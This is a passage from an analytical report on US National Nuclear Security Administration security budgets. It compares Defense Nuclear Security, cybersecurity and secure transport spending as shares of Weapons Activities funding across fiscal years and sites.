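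Exchange Monitor's *Senate stopgap extends time for fiscal 2027 DOE, NNSA funding decisions* reported that a stopgap "could give lawmakers time" to settle their differences over the request. A stopgap can also delay planned increases, but security loses relatively little from that delay. The law covers 72 days, about a fifth of the year. At an even rate, DNS receives about $246 million over that period, $12 million less than under the request. Weapons Activities as a whole receives about $4.0 billion, almost $1.4 billion less.

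Another stopgap looked likely at the end of November. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the administration had suggested an extension through 31 March, while some Democrats preferred one ending in February. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he heard no one talking about finishing the regular bills first.

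Budgets are often late, so this delay is weak evidence of the final amount. The President signed the FY2026 Energy and Water act on 23 January 2026, almost four months into that fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The stopgap doesn't create a separate FY2027 total, because the government charges the money spent under it to the full-year appropriation once Congress passes that act.

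### Projections to 2031

DOE's FY2027 request includes projections for the following four years.

| Fiscal year | DNS ($ million) | Weapons Activities ($ million) | Narrow share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,305.8 | 27,441 | 4.8% |
| 2028 | 1,331.9 | 27,986 | 4.8% |
| 2029 | 1,358.5 | 28,543 | 4.8% |
| 2030 | 1,385.7 | 29,111 | 4.8% |
| 2031 | 1,413.4 | 29,694 | 4.8% |

In the projection, DNS grows by exactly 2.0% every year, and the account grows at almost the same rate. A forecast based on the sites' security needs would be unlikely to grow so steadily, because spending on guard contracts, equipment replacements and new buildings doesn't rise evenly from year to year. The projection looks like the FY2027 request with a standard annual increase, so the constant 4.8% share adds little information beyond the request.

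The projected DNS budget is tight. DNS would have the same purchasing power in FY2031 as in FY2027 if inflation is 2% a year, and about 4% less if inflation is 3%. In either case, NNSA could not fund a large new guard force without saving money elsewhere.

Two planned buildings at Los Alamos also show how the choice of budget line affects the share. DOE projects $98.7 million in FY2030 for a protective force facility and the same amount in FY2031 for a protective forces support facility. Both are for guards, but DOE lists them under Infrastructure and Operations, whereas the Y-12 project was part of DNS. Counting them as security would raise the share from 4.8% to 5.1% in each year. The amounts are probably placeholders, since DOE also enters $98.7 million for the first year of three other projects.

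NNSA abandoned its 2004 plan for security spending within a year. A new threat standard before FY2031 could make its current projections obsolete just as quickly.

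## Adding cybersecurity and weapons transport to the count

Adding cybersecurity and secure transport to DNS raises security's share of the FY2026 account from 6.1% to 10.1%. The accuracy of the higher figure depends on how much of NNSA's computing and transport budgets pays for protection.

### What the information technology line buys

Congress provided $688.0 million for NNSA's Information Technology and Cybersecurity line in FY2026. Only $356.6 million of it, or 52%, was for cybersecurity, according to the Department of Energy's FY2027 request.

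| Part of the line ($ million) | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: site infrastructure | 149.5 | 150.3 | 203.3 |
| Cybersecurity: enterprise operations | 181.5 | 206.3 | 246.3 |
| Cybersecurity subtotal | 331.1 | 356.6 | 449.6 |
| Information technology | 267.3 | 331.4 | 485.4 |
| Total | 598.4 | 688.0 | 935.0 |

About 86% of the "Site infrastructure" money supports cybersecurity staff at the laboratories and plants, so the name is misleading. At that rate, the FY2026 amount covered about $129 million in staff costs and $21 million in systems. Recent work at the sites has focused on the computers that control industrial machinery.

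Enterprise operations covers the work NNSA does centrally. It funds an operations center that monitors classified and unclassified networks around the clock and responds to attacks, for NNSA and some other parts of DOE. It also funds tests in which friendly teams try to break into NNSA's systems, and a gradual move to "zero trust", a design in which a network keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside it.

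The information technology half pays mostly for things NNSA would need even without a threat of espionage, such as cloud hosting, video calls, applications for federal staff and communications for nuclear emergency teams. It also pays for the Enterprise Secure Network, which connects the sites and carries classified nuclear weapons information.

The line between information technology and cybersecurity is debatable. That network presumably costs more than an ordinary one because it is built to carry secrets, and the extra cost is arguably security. Some of the FY2027 increase for information technology would also fix weaknesses in high-risk classified systems. But the cybersecurity half includes directory services and other functions that any large employer needs. DOE gives the information technology half as a single amount, so there is no sound way to count part of it as security. The cybersecurity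 subtotal is the best available figure, though it may be somewhat low.

### Cybersecurity spending since 2012

In FY2012 cybersecurity had its own budget line of $126.4 million. For FY2013, the Department of Energy proposed merging it with the office computing of NNSA's federal staff under the name "NNSA CIO Activities" (for chief information officer). The department argued in its *FY 2013 Congressional Budget Request* (2012) that cybersecurity projects depended on information technology investments and that managing the two together would direct money better.

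The merger made cybersecurity funding appear to grow. DOE requested $155.0 million for the new line, 23% more than the old one had received. But $30.0 million of that was for office computing, most of which NNSA had previously funded from a different account. The remaining $125.0 million, for the work the old line had covered, was 1% less than in FY2012.

The line got its present name in the Department of Energy's *FY 2015 Congressional Budget Request* (2014), which put cybersecurity at $109.4 million in FY2014. That subtotal covers slightly less than today's. At the time, DOE listed the security operations center and identity systems, which it now describes as cybersecurity, under "Enterprise Secure Computing", a $10.0 million item for classified computing. The second row below adds that whole item to the FY2014 amount to show the largest difference the change could make.

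| | FY2014 enacted ($ million) | FY2026 enacted ($ million) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity subtotal | 109.4 | 356.6 | 226% |
| Cybersecurity, with Enterprise Secure Computing added to FY2014 | 119.4 | 356.6 | 199% |
| DNS | 665.0 | 1,245.4 | 87% |
| Weapons Activities | 7,781.0 | 20,378.0 | 162% |

From FY2012 to FY2026, cybersecurity funding roughly tripled while DNS funding less than doubled. Excluding the FY2026 increase at Savannah River, DNS funding grew by 69%. For every dollar of DNS funding, NNSA had 18 cents for cybersecurity in FY2012 and 29 cents in FY2026. The FY2027 request would raise that to 34 cents.

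Cybersecurity's share of the whole Weapons Activities account has hardly grown, though. It was 1.6% in FY2002 and 1.75% in both FY2012 and FY2026. Over the long run, cybersecurity funding has kept pace with the weapons programs, while conventional security funding has fallen behind.

One plausible reason is that the cost of defending networks grows with the number of people and machines using them, while a fence costs about the same however many people work inside it. DOE put the workforce at NNSA's sites at about 30,000 in 2014 and about 60,000 in 2026.

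DOE did not foresee this growth. In 2014 it asked for a temporary increase to $144.8 million for FY2015, partly to modernize almost 100 network sensors and more than 70 servers. It expected cybersecurity funding to fall afterward and to be only $125.6 million in FY2019. The FY2025 amount was 2.6 times that FY2019 projection.

### How NNSA moves weapons and nuclear material

The NNSA's Secure Transportation Asset program carries warheads, plutonium pits, other nuclear material and weapon parts by road and air. Road cargo travels in heavily modified tractor-trailers escorted by armed federal agents, and a control center in Albuquerque tracks the convoys. According to the Department of Energy, the program has not lost any cargo or released any radiation on a shipment since it began in 1974.

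The agents are federal employees, unlike the contractor guards at the sites. The FY2026 budget covered 502 full-time federal positions, including pilots and support staff.

| Part of the program ($ million) | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Program direction: pay, travel and other costs of federal staff | 149.2 | 144.0 |
| Mobile Guardian Transporter, a new armored trailer | 130.5 | 195.8 |
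| Mission capacity: other vehicles, aircraft and agents' equipment | 71.0 | 148.3 |
| Facilities and communications | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Security and safety capability: training, exercises and new defenses | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Program management | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Total | 448.8 | 587.1 |

The new trailer took 29% of the program's FY2026 budget. In the FY2027 request, the trailer and a $64.0 million replacement for a Boeing 737 that is about 40 years old total $259.8 million, or 44% of the program's budget. These percentages are minimums, because the mission capacity money also buys escort and support vehicles. The trailer and the aircraft account for 94% of the requested increase.

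The new weapons transport trailer is late. The current model was nearing the end of its 20-year service life when the Department of Energy's *FY 2016 Congressional Budget* (2015) gave FY2020 as the earliest date for fielding a replacement. DOE now expects to complete the first production unit in FY2029 and is paying to keep the old trailers running until then. It estimates that the new trailers will cost $1,871 million, with funding through FY2031, so transport spending will probably stay high for several years.

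Program direction, which covers spending on people, grew by 54% from FY2014 to FY2026, while the operations and equipment budget, which covers everything else, grew by 165%. NNSA has had trouble keeping enough agents, and in 2026 it gave them a 10% pay supplement on top of a 3.8% raise for law enforcement officers. Its FY2027 salary budget would still fall, because junior agents are replacing more experienced ones.

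### An armed force that also hauls freight

Transport can be counted as security because its agents guard the weapons they move. They train in tactics, firearms and surveillance detection, and fight mock battles to test their defenses. The new trailer's design includes a system for delaying intruders. NNSA is also developing defenses against drones for moving convoys, and the Congressional Research Service reports that a Senate bill would extend NNSA's legal authority to counter drones so that it covers some transport operations. A warhead on a highway needs protection as much as one in a bunker at Pantex, and leaving convoys out would treat the cost of protecting weapons in transit as zero.

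The case against counting transport as security is that the program would exist without any threat of theft. NNSA makes pits in New Mexico and assembles warheads in Texas, so it has to move the parts. DOE sets the size of the agent force based on projected workload, which depends on the weapons production schedule. Some of the cargo is non-nuclear. The trailers also have to protect their contents in a crash, which is a safety requirement, and NNSA's counterterrorism office uses the aircraft too. DOE's FY2013 request supports this view, since it put DNS and cybersecurity under the heading "safeguards and security" but listed transport with the warhead programs.

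Both arguments are sound, and the budget doesn't fully separate the two functions, but it allows some intermediate estimates. Each row below adds a different amount of transport spending to DNS and cybersecurity.

| Transport spending counted as security | FY2026 share | FY2027 request share |
|---|---|---|
| None (middle share) | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Federal staff, plus security and safety capability | 8.8% | 7.1% |
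| Everything except the new trailer and 737 | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| Everything (broad share) | 10.1% | 8.5% |

The second row is the closest measure of spending on the armed force, although it includes pilots and office staff and omits the agents' vehicles. The broad share is best treated as an upper estimate of what NNSA spends on protection through these three budget lines. It is still useful because it requires no judgment about which trucks count as security.

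### Calculating the three shares

The FY2026 calculation uses four amounts, all in millions of dollars:

- DNS: 1,245.4
- Cybersecurity: 356.6
- Secure transport: 448.8
- Weapons Activities: 20,378.0

DNS alone gives the narrow share of 6.1%. Adding cybersecurity brings the sum to 1,602.0 and gives the middle share of 7.9% (1,602.0 ÷ 20,378.0). Adding transport as well brings the sum to 2,050.8 and gives the broad share of 10.1% (2,050.8 ÷ 20,378.0).

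| | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS ($ million) | 1,084.1 | 1,245.4 | 1,305.8 |
| Cybersecurity ($ million) | 331.1 | 356.6 | 449.6 |
| Secure transport ($ million) | 354.2 | 448.8 | 587.1 |
| Weapons Activities ($ million) | 19,293.0 | 20,378.0 | 27,441.2 |
| Narrow share | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Middle share | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Broad share | 9.2% | 10.1% | 8.5% |

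All three shares rise in FY2026 and fall in the FY2027 request. The increase in DNS funding at Savannah River adds about 0.6 percentage points to each FY2026 share. Without it, the middle share would have been 7.3%, the same as in FY2025, but the broad share would still have risen to 9.5% because of transport.

The request would increase funding by 26% for cybersecurity and 31% for transport, compared with 5% for DNS. Both increases are smaller than the 35% proposed for the whole account, so security's share still falls when cybersecurity and transport are included, though more slowly.

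As with the narrow share, the size of the fall depends on the account total. If the FY2026 total includes the money from Public Law 119-21, the FY2026 broad share is 8.5%, and the FY2027 request would leave it unchanged. If Congress funded all three lines at the levels DOE requested but adopted the House Appropriations Committee's smaller total, the FY2027 broad share would be 10.6%, higher than in FY2026.

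A common mistake in calculating the middle share is to add the whole information technology line instead of only its cybersecurity portion. The Congressional Research Service's table, for example, lists $688.0 million for the line without a cybersecurity subtotal, so a reader could easily count it all as security. This would make the FY2026 share (1,245.4 + 688.0) ÷ 20,378.0, or 9.5%.

| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
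|---|---|---|---|
| Middle share | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| With the whole information technology line | 8.7% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Overstatement, in percentage points | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The mistake nearly doubles cybersecurity's contribution in FY2026. It also makes the middle share fall by only 0.6 percentage points from FY2025 to the FY2027 request, instead of 0.9, because ordinary computing is growing faster than cybersecurity.

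Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, part of Stockpile Management, could arguably count as security but is not included in any of the three shares. It works to prevent and detect sabotage of weapons and of the equipment used to design, make and test them. It received $117.2 million in FY2026, and including it would raise the broad share to 10.6%. The program is closer to engineering than to guarding a site, since much of its work is designing systems that are hard to subvert, but it is relevant to readers interested in tampering as well as theft.

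### The shares in FY2012 and FY2014

The older budget requests supply enough figures to calculate the middle and broad shares for two earlier years.

| Fiscal year (enacted) | Middle share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.4% | 14.8% |
| 2014 | 10.0% | 12.7% |
| 2025 | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| 2026 | 7.9% | 10.1% |

These figures help date the long decline in security's share. The FY2012 middle share was above the 10.0% of FY2002, so security's share peaked after FY2004 and was still high a decade after the September 2001 attacks. The FY2012 share was also close to the 11% that DOE had projected in early 2005.

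Between FY2012 and FY2014, the shares fell partly because funding for DNS, cybersecurity and transport each fell in dollar terms, while the account grew by 8%. In its FY2013 request, DOE gave two main reasons for a proposed $52.4 million cut to DNS. Lawrence Livermore was giving up its Category I nuclear material, and sites that still held such material would reduce their guard forces by 5%. DOE also proposed a smaller cut to transport, which it attributed to completing aircraft upgrades and the resulting savings. After FY2014, funding for all three lines grew, but their shares fell because the rest of the account grew faster.

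The account's scope has also changed. In FY2014 it included $228.2 million for nuclear counterterrorism and emergency response, which NNSA now funds from its nonproliferation account. Removing that money raises the FY2014 middle share from 10.0% to 10.3%, so the decline since then is slightly larger than the table shows.

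## Security funding site by site

The narrow share of 6.1% for FY2026 is an average across sites whose shares vary widely. DNS accounted for 20.6% of weapons funding at the Nevada National Security Site and 2.6% at the Kansas City plant, according to the site tables in the Department of Energy's FY2027 request.

| Site | DNS, FY2026 ($ million) | Weapons Activities, FY2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
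| Nevada | 141.9 | 688.3 | 20.6% |
| Pantex | 180.2 | 1,168.0 | 15.4% |
| Y-12 | 219.4 | 2,359.1 | 9.3% |
| Savannah River | 131.1 | 1,801.5 | 7.3% |
| Livermore | 100.6 | 2,295.5 | 4.4% |
| Los Alamos | 156.3 | 4,336.2 | 3.6% |
| Sandia | 95.2 | 2,699.2 | 3.5% |
| Kansas City | 39.8 | 1,535.3 | 2.6% |
| All eight sites | 1,064.6 | 16,883.2 | 6.3% |
| Headquarters and Albuquerque offices | 180.9 | 2,925.6 | 6.2% |
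| Other places | 0 | 569.2 | 0% |
| Total | 1,245.4 | 20,378.0 | 6.1% |

The $180.9 million at headquarters ($159.0 million) and Albuquerque ($21.9 million) belongs to no single site, and DOE does not break down either amount. Some of it probably funds central programs that will eventually benefit the sites, such as Caerus, the new security system. Dividing the central money among the eight sites in proportion to their DNS funding would raise each site's share by about a sixth, to 18.1% at Pantex and 3.0% at Kansas City.

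Livermore manages Argus, the older security system, for the whole complex, and Sandia hosts a center that develops physical security technology. DNS pays for both, so the shares at these two laboratories include some spending that protects other sites.

Central funding grew by 38% in FY2026, from $130.7 million to about $180 million. Excluding Savannah River and the Y-12 construction project, DNS funding rose by $94.1 million, and central funding accounted for more than half of that increase. At the seven sites other than Savannah River, funding for day-to-day security rose by 4.9%, slightly less than the weapons account.

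### What each site has to guard

Pantex, Y-12, Los Alamos, Nevada and Savannah River hold assembled weapons or large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Each received at least $131 million from DNS in FY2026. The other three sites, Livermore, Sandia and Kansas City, received at most $101 million each. The first five received 78% of the DNS money that went to sites, but only 61% of the weapons funding.

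Guarding such material has a high minimum cost. A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed around the clock needs just over four full-time officers, before allowing for leave and training. At the average of about $300,000 per officer, one post costs roughly $1.3 million a year, even if the building it protects is idle.

Land area explains much less. The Nevada site covers about 1,350 square miles, around 30 times the 28,000 acres that the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, gave for Los Alamos in a table of FY2005 budgets. Yet Nevada has the smaller security budget. Most of the site is empty desert, so NNSA can concentrate its guards around the few places that hold something worth stealing.

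A site's security share also depends on how much other work it does. Nevada has only the fourth-largest DNS budget, but it has the smallest weapons budget. If every site kept its actual DNS funding but had the average weapons budget of $2,110 million, Nevada's share would be 6.7% and Los Alamos's would be 7.4%.

Construction is the most changeable part of that other work. The next table removes the construction projects that DOE lists separately at each site.

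| Site | What needs the most protection | Construction, FY2026 ($ million) | DNS share without construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Plutonium for experiments | 0 | 20.6% |
| Savannah River | Plutonium and tritium | 1,078.0 | 18.1% |
| Pantex | Assembled warheads and stored pits | 0 | 15.4% |
| Y-12 | Highly enriched uranium | 716.5 | 13.4% |
| Livermore | Warhead designs | 25.0 | 4.4% |
| Los Alamos | Plutonium and warhead designs | 483.9 | 4.1% |
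| Sandia | Designs of non-nuclear parts | 49.0 | 3.6% |
| Kansas City | Non-nuclear parts | 0 | 2.6% |

The sites now fall into two groups, those where security takes 4.4% or less of weapons funding and those where it takes 13.4% or more. Savannah River's share changes the most, because a single plutonium plant accounts for 60% of its weapons funding. Los Alamos is the only site with nuclear material where the share is low. It has a large guarded plutonium operation, but its research, computing and engineering programs make security a smaller part of the total.

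Security takes a larger share of funding at Pantex than at the design labs, because assembling warheads needs less expensive equipment than designing them. In FY2026 the plant received $180.2 million for security and $199.3 million for Production Operations, the budget line that supports its manufacturing. According to a site description for FY2005 published by the Los Alamos Study Group, Pantex was also storing surplus pits until they could go to Los Alamos. Stored pits need guards but bring in little other funding, which raises security's share.

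The sites also differ in the kind of protection they pay for. Livermore received $84.4 million for information technology and cybersecurity, or 84 cents for every dollar of DNS funding. The figure was 70 cents at Kansas City and 66 cents at Sandia, but only 9 cents at Y-12 and 8 cents at Pantex. DOE doesn't separate cybersecurity from ordinary computing in the site tables, so a middle share can't be calculated for each site. The pattern still fits the sites' work, because those without large stocks of nuclear material mainly have information and technology to protect and have many computer users.

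### Why Nevada's share would fall to 12.2%

Under the FY2027 request, Nevada's DNS funding would rise by 4%, but its share of the site's budget would fall from 20.6% to 12.2% because the rest of the budget would grow much faster.

| Part of Nevada's weapons funding ($ million) | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction projects | 0 | 288.8 | +288.8 |
| Running, maintaining and renewing facilities | 315.6 | 441.5 | +125.9 |
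| Research, without construction | 139.6 | 214.9 | +75.3 |
| Production and stockpile work | 40.9 | 69.5 | +28.6 |
| Defense Nuclear Security | 141.9 | 147.8 | +5.8 |
| Information technology, cybersecurity and transport | 50.3 | 50.5 | +0.2 |
| Total | 688.3 | 1,213.0 | +524.6 |

The first row covers three projects. The largest, at $150.6 million, would expand U1a, the site's underground complex for plutonium experiments. The other two would pay for a new entrance to the underground laboratory ($50.0 million) and prepare space for an experimental machine called ZEUS ($88.2 million).

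Adding the changes one at a time shows how the share falls:

1. In FY2026, security is $141.9 million out of $688.3 million, or 20.6%.
2. The security increase alone would raise the share to 21.3%.
3. Adding the construction projects brings the total to $983.0 million and the share down to 15.0%.
4. Adding the growth in research, maintenance and other work brings the total to $1,213.0 million and the share to 12.2%.

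With 3% inflation, Nevada's security budget would grow by about 1% in real terms over the whole period.

Nevada's FY2026 security share of 20.6% is also an unusual starting point, because the regular appropriation that year included no construction money for the site. In FY2025, when the share was 18.2%, Nevada had $74.6 million for construction. The site tables exclude money from Public Law 119-21. If NNSA used some of it for construction in Nevada, the 20.6% overstates security's share of the site's available funding in FY2026.

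### Whether the ranking lasts

The next table compares FY2026 with the years on either side. FY2025 is the only earlier year with a DNS amount for every site.

| Site | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 18.2% | 20.6% | 12.2% |
| Pantex | 15.7% | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| Y-12 | 9.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Savannah River | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| Livermore | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
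| Los Alamos | 3.5% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Sandia | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Kansas City | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Apart from Savannah River, the sites ranked in the same order in FY2025 and FY2026. In the FY2027 request, Pantex passes Nevada, and Sandia narrowly passes Los Alamos, where plutonium funding grows by more than $1 billion. Nevada, Pantex and Y-12 rank highest in all three years, and Kansas City ranks lowest except in FY2025, when Savannah River was lower.

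Under the FY2027 request, Kansas City's DNS funding would rise by 31%, the fastest growth of any site, which DOE links to the plant's expansion. Its weapons funding would rise by 38%, so security's share would fall. Kansas City and Savannah River together would receive more than half of the $60.4 million increase in DNS funding.

Savannah River's share was low in FY2025, before security costs were transferred from the cleanup account. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) make it possible to add the two accounts together.

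| Savannah River ($ million) | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security paid by DNS | 9.9 | 131.1 | 153.5 |
| Security paid by the cleanup account | 170.0 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| Total | 179.9 | 201.7 | 228.3 |
| Share of all DOE funding for the site | 5.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

About $99 million of the $121.2 million DNS increase in FY2026 therefore matches a cut in the cleanup account. The remaining $22 million was new money, and total security funding at the site grew by 12%. The site's share of DOE funding barely changed. The last row includes the federal operations office at Savannah River, because DOE lists the cleanup account's security money there.

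DOE has requested $22.3 million more for DNS at Savannah River in FY2027, so security funding there is still growing after the transfer. DNS funding for everything else would grow by 7% from FY2025 to FY2027, less than the 9% calculated by assuming a flat budget at Savannah River.

Y-12's security share also depends on where DOE lists a project. In FY2025 the site's budget included $195.3 million for a lithium plant. In FY2026 DOE listed $270.0 million for the same plant under headquarters and the Y-12 field office, which made the site's weapons budget look smaller. Counting that money as part of Y-12 lowers its FY2026 share from 9.3% to 8.3%.

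The sites' weapons budgets allow a rougher test for the 2000s. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a watchdog group that opposes nuclear weapons, compiled the figures from NNSA's FY2009 request.

| Site | Weapons funding, FY2009 request ($ million) | Weapons funding, FY2026 enacted ($ million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 273.6 | 688.3 | 2.5 times |
| Pantex | 511.4 | 1,168.0 | 2.3 times |
| Y-12 | 684.6 | 2,359.1 | 3.4 times |
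| Savannah River | 182.4 | 1,801.5 | 9.9 times |
| Livermore | 950.8 | 2,295.5 | 2.4 times |
| Los Alamos | 1,371.9 | 4,336.2 | 3.2 times |
| Sandia | 997.2 | 2,699.2 | 2.7 times |
| Kansas City | 477.7 | 1,535.3 | 3.2 times |

These budgets make it likely that Pantex also had a much higher security share than Los Alamos in FY2009. To match Pantex's share, Los Alamos would have needed 2.7 times Pantex's security budget, and in FY2026 it had less than Pantex. Nevada's share was probably higher than Pantex's, since that required only more than 53% of Pantex's security budget, and in FY2026 Nevada had 79%.

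The order of the laboratories is less certain. Livermore still had Category I material in 2009, so its share was probably further above those of Sandia and Kansas City than it is now. Savannah River can't be ranked without the amount the cleanup account paid for security that year.

### Shares of whole laboratory budgets

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia also work on nonproliferation, energy and basic science, and do work for other agencies. Their guards protect that work too, so dividing DNS funding by weapons funding alone overstates security's share of each laboratory's total budget.

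DOE's laboratory tables, which cover every program the department funds, list total FY2026 funding of $5,125.3 million for Los Alamos, $2,646.5 million for Livermore and $3,205.3 million for Sandia. Weapons Activities supplied between 84% and 87% of each lab's total, so security's share of total DOE funding is only modestly lower than its share of Weapons Activities funding.

| Laboratory, FY2026 | Share of Weapons Activities | Share of all DOE funding | Share including work for others (estimate) |
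|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Livermore | 4.4% | 3.8% | |
| Sandia | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The last column uses estimated totals. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* puts the laboratory's work for customers outside DOE at $225 million a year, based on past years. That brings its FY2026 total to about $5.4 billion. The group's *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* uses an estimate of $1.6 billion a year for such work, which brings Sandia's total to about $4.8 billion.

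The Sandia estimate has good support. Sandia National Laboratories reported $1,599.9 million of outside work in FY2025, and the Department of Defense paid for 85% of it. The Los Alamos estimate is less certain, but even if outside work there were twice as large as estimated, the laboratory's share would fall only from 2.9% to 2.8%.

Livermore's cell is blank because there is no comparable estimate of its outside work. Livermore would need about $800 million of outside work a year for its share to fall to Los Alamos's level. With $500 million, its share would be 3.2%.

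Sandia's DOE total is also uncertain, because the laboratory reported $4,167.6 million from DOE in FY2025 while DOE's tables list $3,563.7 million. The tables exclude the use of money left over from earlier years, which may explain part of the gap. Sandia may also count money that DOE first assigns to headquarters and later passes on. After adding the outside work to both totals, Sandia's FY2025 security share is 1.6% using the laboratory's figure and 1.8% using DOE's.

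These shares exclude what outside customers pay toward base security, so Sandia's figures are somewhat too low when the total includes its outside work.

Sandia's security funding is also low for the size of its staff. DNS provided $93.2 million in FY2025, or about $5,700 for each of the 16,320 employees the laboratory reported at the end of that year. Across NNSA's sites, DNS funding averaged roughly $18,000 per person. Sandia's figure is lower partly because it doesn't have to guard large stocks of plutonium or uranium. Its main campus is also on Kirtland Air Force Base, where the Air Force presumably pays for some of the access control.

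The three laboratories have grown at different rates. The Department of Energy's *FY 2005 Congressional Budget Request Laboratory Tables* (2004) and *FY 2010 Congressional Budget Request Laboratory Tables* (2009) give earlier totals.

| Laboratory | DOE funding, FY2004 ($ million) | FY2009 | FY2026 | Growth since FY2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1,664.2 | 1,884.9 | 5,125.3 | 3.1 times |
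| Livermore | 1,130.5 | 1,167.5 | 2,646.5 | 2.3 times |
| Sandia | 1,541.4 | 1,322.2 | 3,205.3 | 2.1 times |

Los Alamos's budget has tripled since FY2004, with nearly all of the growth coming after FY2009. Security funding for the whole weapons complex grew to only about 2.3 times its FY2004 level, though the FY2004 amount included cybersecurity. Unless security funding at Los Alamos grew much faster than average, it is a smaller share of the laboratory's budget than it was two decades ago.

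### Lawrence Berkeley and other science laboratories

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in Berkeley, California, does unclassified research and makes no weapons. Its safeguards and security line was $8.0 million in FY2026, or 0.9% of the $890.3 million it received from the Department of Energy's Office of Science. The department's *Funding by Site Detail* also gives the corresponding figures for the other laboratories that the office supports.

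| Laboratory, FY2026 | Safeguards and security ($ million) | Office of Science funding ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 4.0 | 607.2 | 0.7% |
| Fermilab | 6.3 | 723.5 | 0.9% |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 8.0 | 890.3 | 0.9% |
| Argonne | 10.1 | 693.2 | 1.5% |
| Brookhaven | 14.7 | 720.1 | 2.0% |
| Oak Ridge | 31.7 | 1,244.3 | 2.5% |

Oak Ridge has the highest share in this group. It runs a research reactor and receives $46.0 million for nuclear operations, so the link between nuclear material and security cost seems to hold outside the weapons complex too. Oak Ridge is a science laboratory, but its share is almost the same as that of the Kansas City weapons plant.

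Livermore can be compared with Berkeley because both are large research laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area. Livermore receives 2.6 times as much DOE funding and 12.6 times as much security funding. Security makes up 3.8% of all DOE funding at Livermore and 0.8% at Berkeley. The difference shows roughly how much classified weapons work adds to the cost of a laboratory that no longer holds Category I material.

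The gap may be narrower than that. The Office of Science had $190.0 million for security in FY2026 but did not assign $82.5 million of it to any laboratory or office. If Berkeley benefited from that money in proportion to its own security line, its security funding would be 1.6% of its science funding instead of 0.9%.

The unassigned money also complicates comparisons over time. Between FY2004 and FY2026, security fell from 3.1% to 1.5% of Argonne's science funding and from 3.9% to 2.0% of Brookhaven's. The two laboratories' security funding grew by about a third, while the office's total security budget tripled from the $62.3 million reported in the Department of Energy's *FY 2005 Congressional Budget*. Much of the growth must therefore have gone elsewhere, probably including services that DOE now buys centrally for the laboratories.

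Berkeley's share would rise to 1.0% in FY2027, for the opposite reason to Nevada's fall. DOE requested the same $8.0 million for security but 14% less for the laboratory's science funding.

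## Security costs that the appropriation does not show

DNS leaves out part of the cost of protecting the weapons sites. DOE expected outside customers to pay $51.2 million of the sites' base security cost in FY2026, and its cleanup account had another $70.6 million for security at Savannah River. Counting both would raise security's FY2026 share from 6.1% to 6.7%. Most of the other omitted costs have no published figure. One of them, the staff time that security rules take up, could be larger than these two amounts combined.

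### What outside customers pay

Under full cost recovery, a site's customers outside DOE pay part of its base security cost, and that money does not pass through DNS. DOE estimated these payments for every site except Savannah River.

| Site | Customers' payments, FY2026 ($ million) | DNS, FY2026 ($ million) | Payments as a percentage of DNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 26.9 | 95.2 | 28.2% |
| Livermore | 12.5 | 100.6 | 12.4% |
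| Kansas City | 3.4 | 39.8 | 8.5% |
| Los Alamos | 5.0 | 156.3 | 3.2% |
| Nevada | 1.7 | 141.9 | 1.2% |
| Y-12 | 1.3 | 219.4 | 0.6% |
| Pantex | 0.5 | 180.2 | 0.3% |
| Seven sites | 51.2 | 933.4 | 5.5% |

The payments are estimates that DOE made for its FY2026 request, while the DNS amounts are enacted.

Sandia receives more than half of the outside customers' payments because it does so much work for them. Pantex, which assembles warheads, has little to offer them. DNS funding therefore understates security spending most at sites where security's share looks low. Pantex received 89% more DNS funding than Sandia in FY2026, but only 48% more when the customers' payments are included.

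Customers now pay a smaller share of the cost than they did when security first got its own budget line. They paid about 7% of the total in FY2001, 5% in FY2002 and 4% in FY2026.

DOE also expected customers to pay $25.7 million toward information technology and cybersecurity in FY2026, including $17.0 million at Sandia. It doesn't split the payments between the two, but if cybersecurity's share is 52%, the same as in the budget line, customers would pay about $13 million for it. DOE gives no total for the extra guards that customers pay for directly.

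### Sandia's share, corrected

Correcting Sandia's security share requires adding the customers' payments to its security budget and also adding the cost of the work those customers pay for to the total. The table uses the estimate of $1.6 billion a year for that work.

| What the calculation includes | Security ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons Activities money only | 95.2 | 2,699.2 | 3.5% |
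| All DOE money | 95.2 | 3,205.3 | 3.0% |
| Weapons Activities money, plus customers' security payments | 122.0 | 2,699.2 | 4.5% |
| All DOE money, plus customers' work but not their security payments | 95.2 | 4,805.3 | 2.0% |
| All DOE money, plus customers' work and security payments | 122.0 | 4,805.3 | 2.5% |

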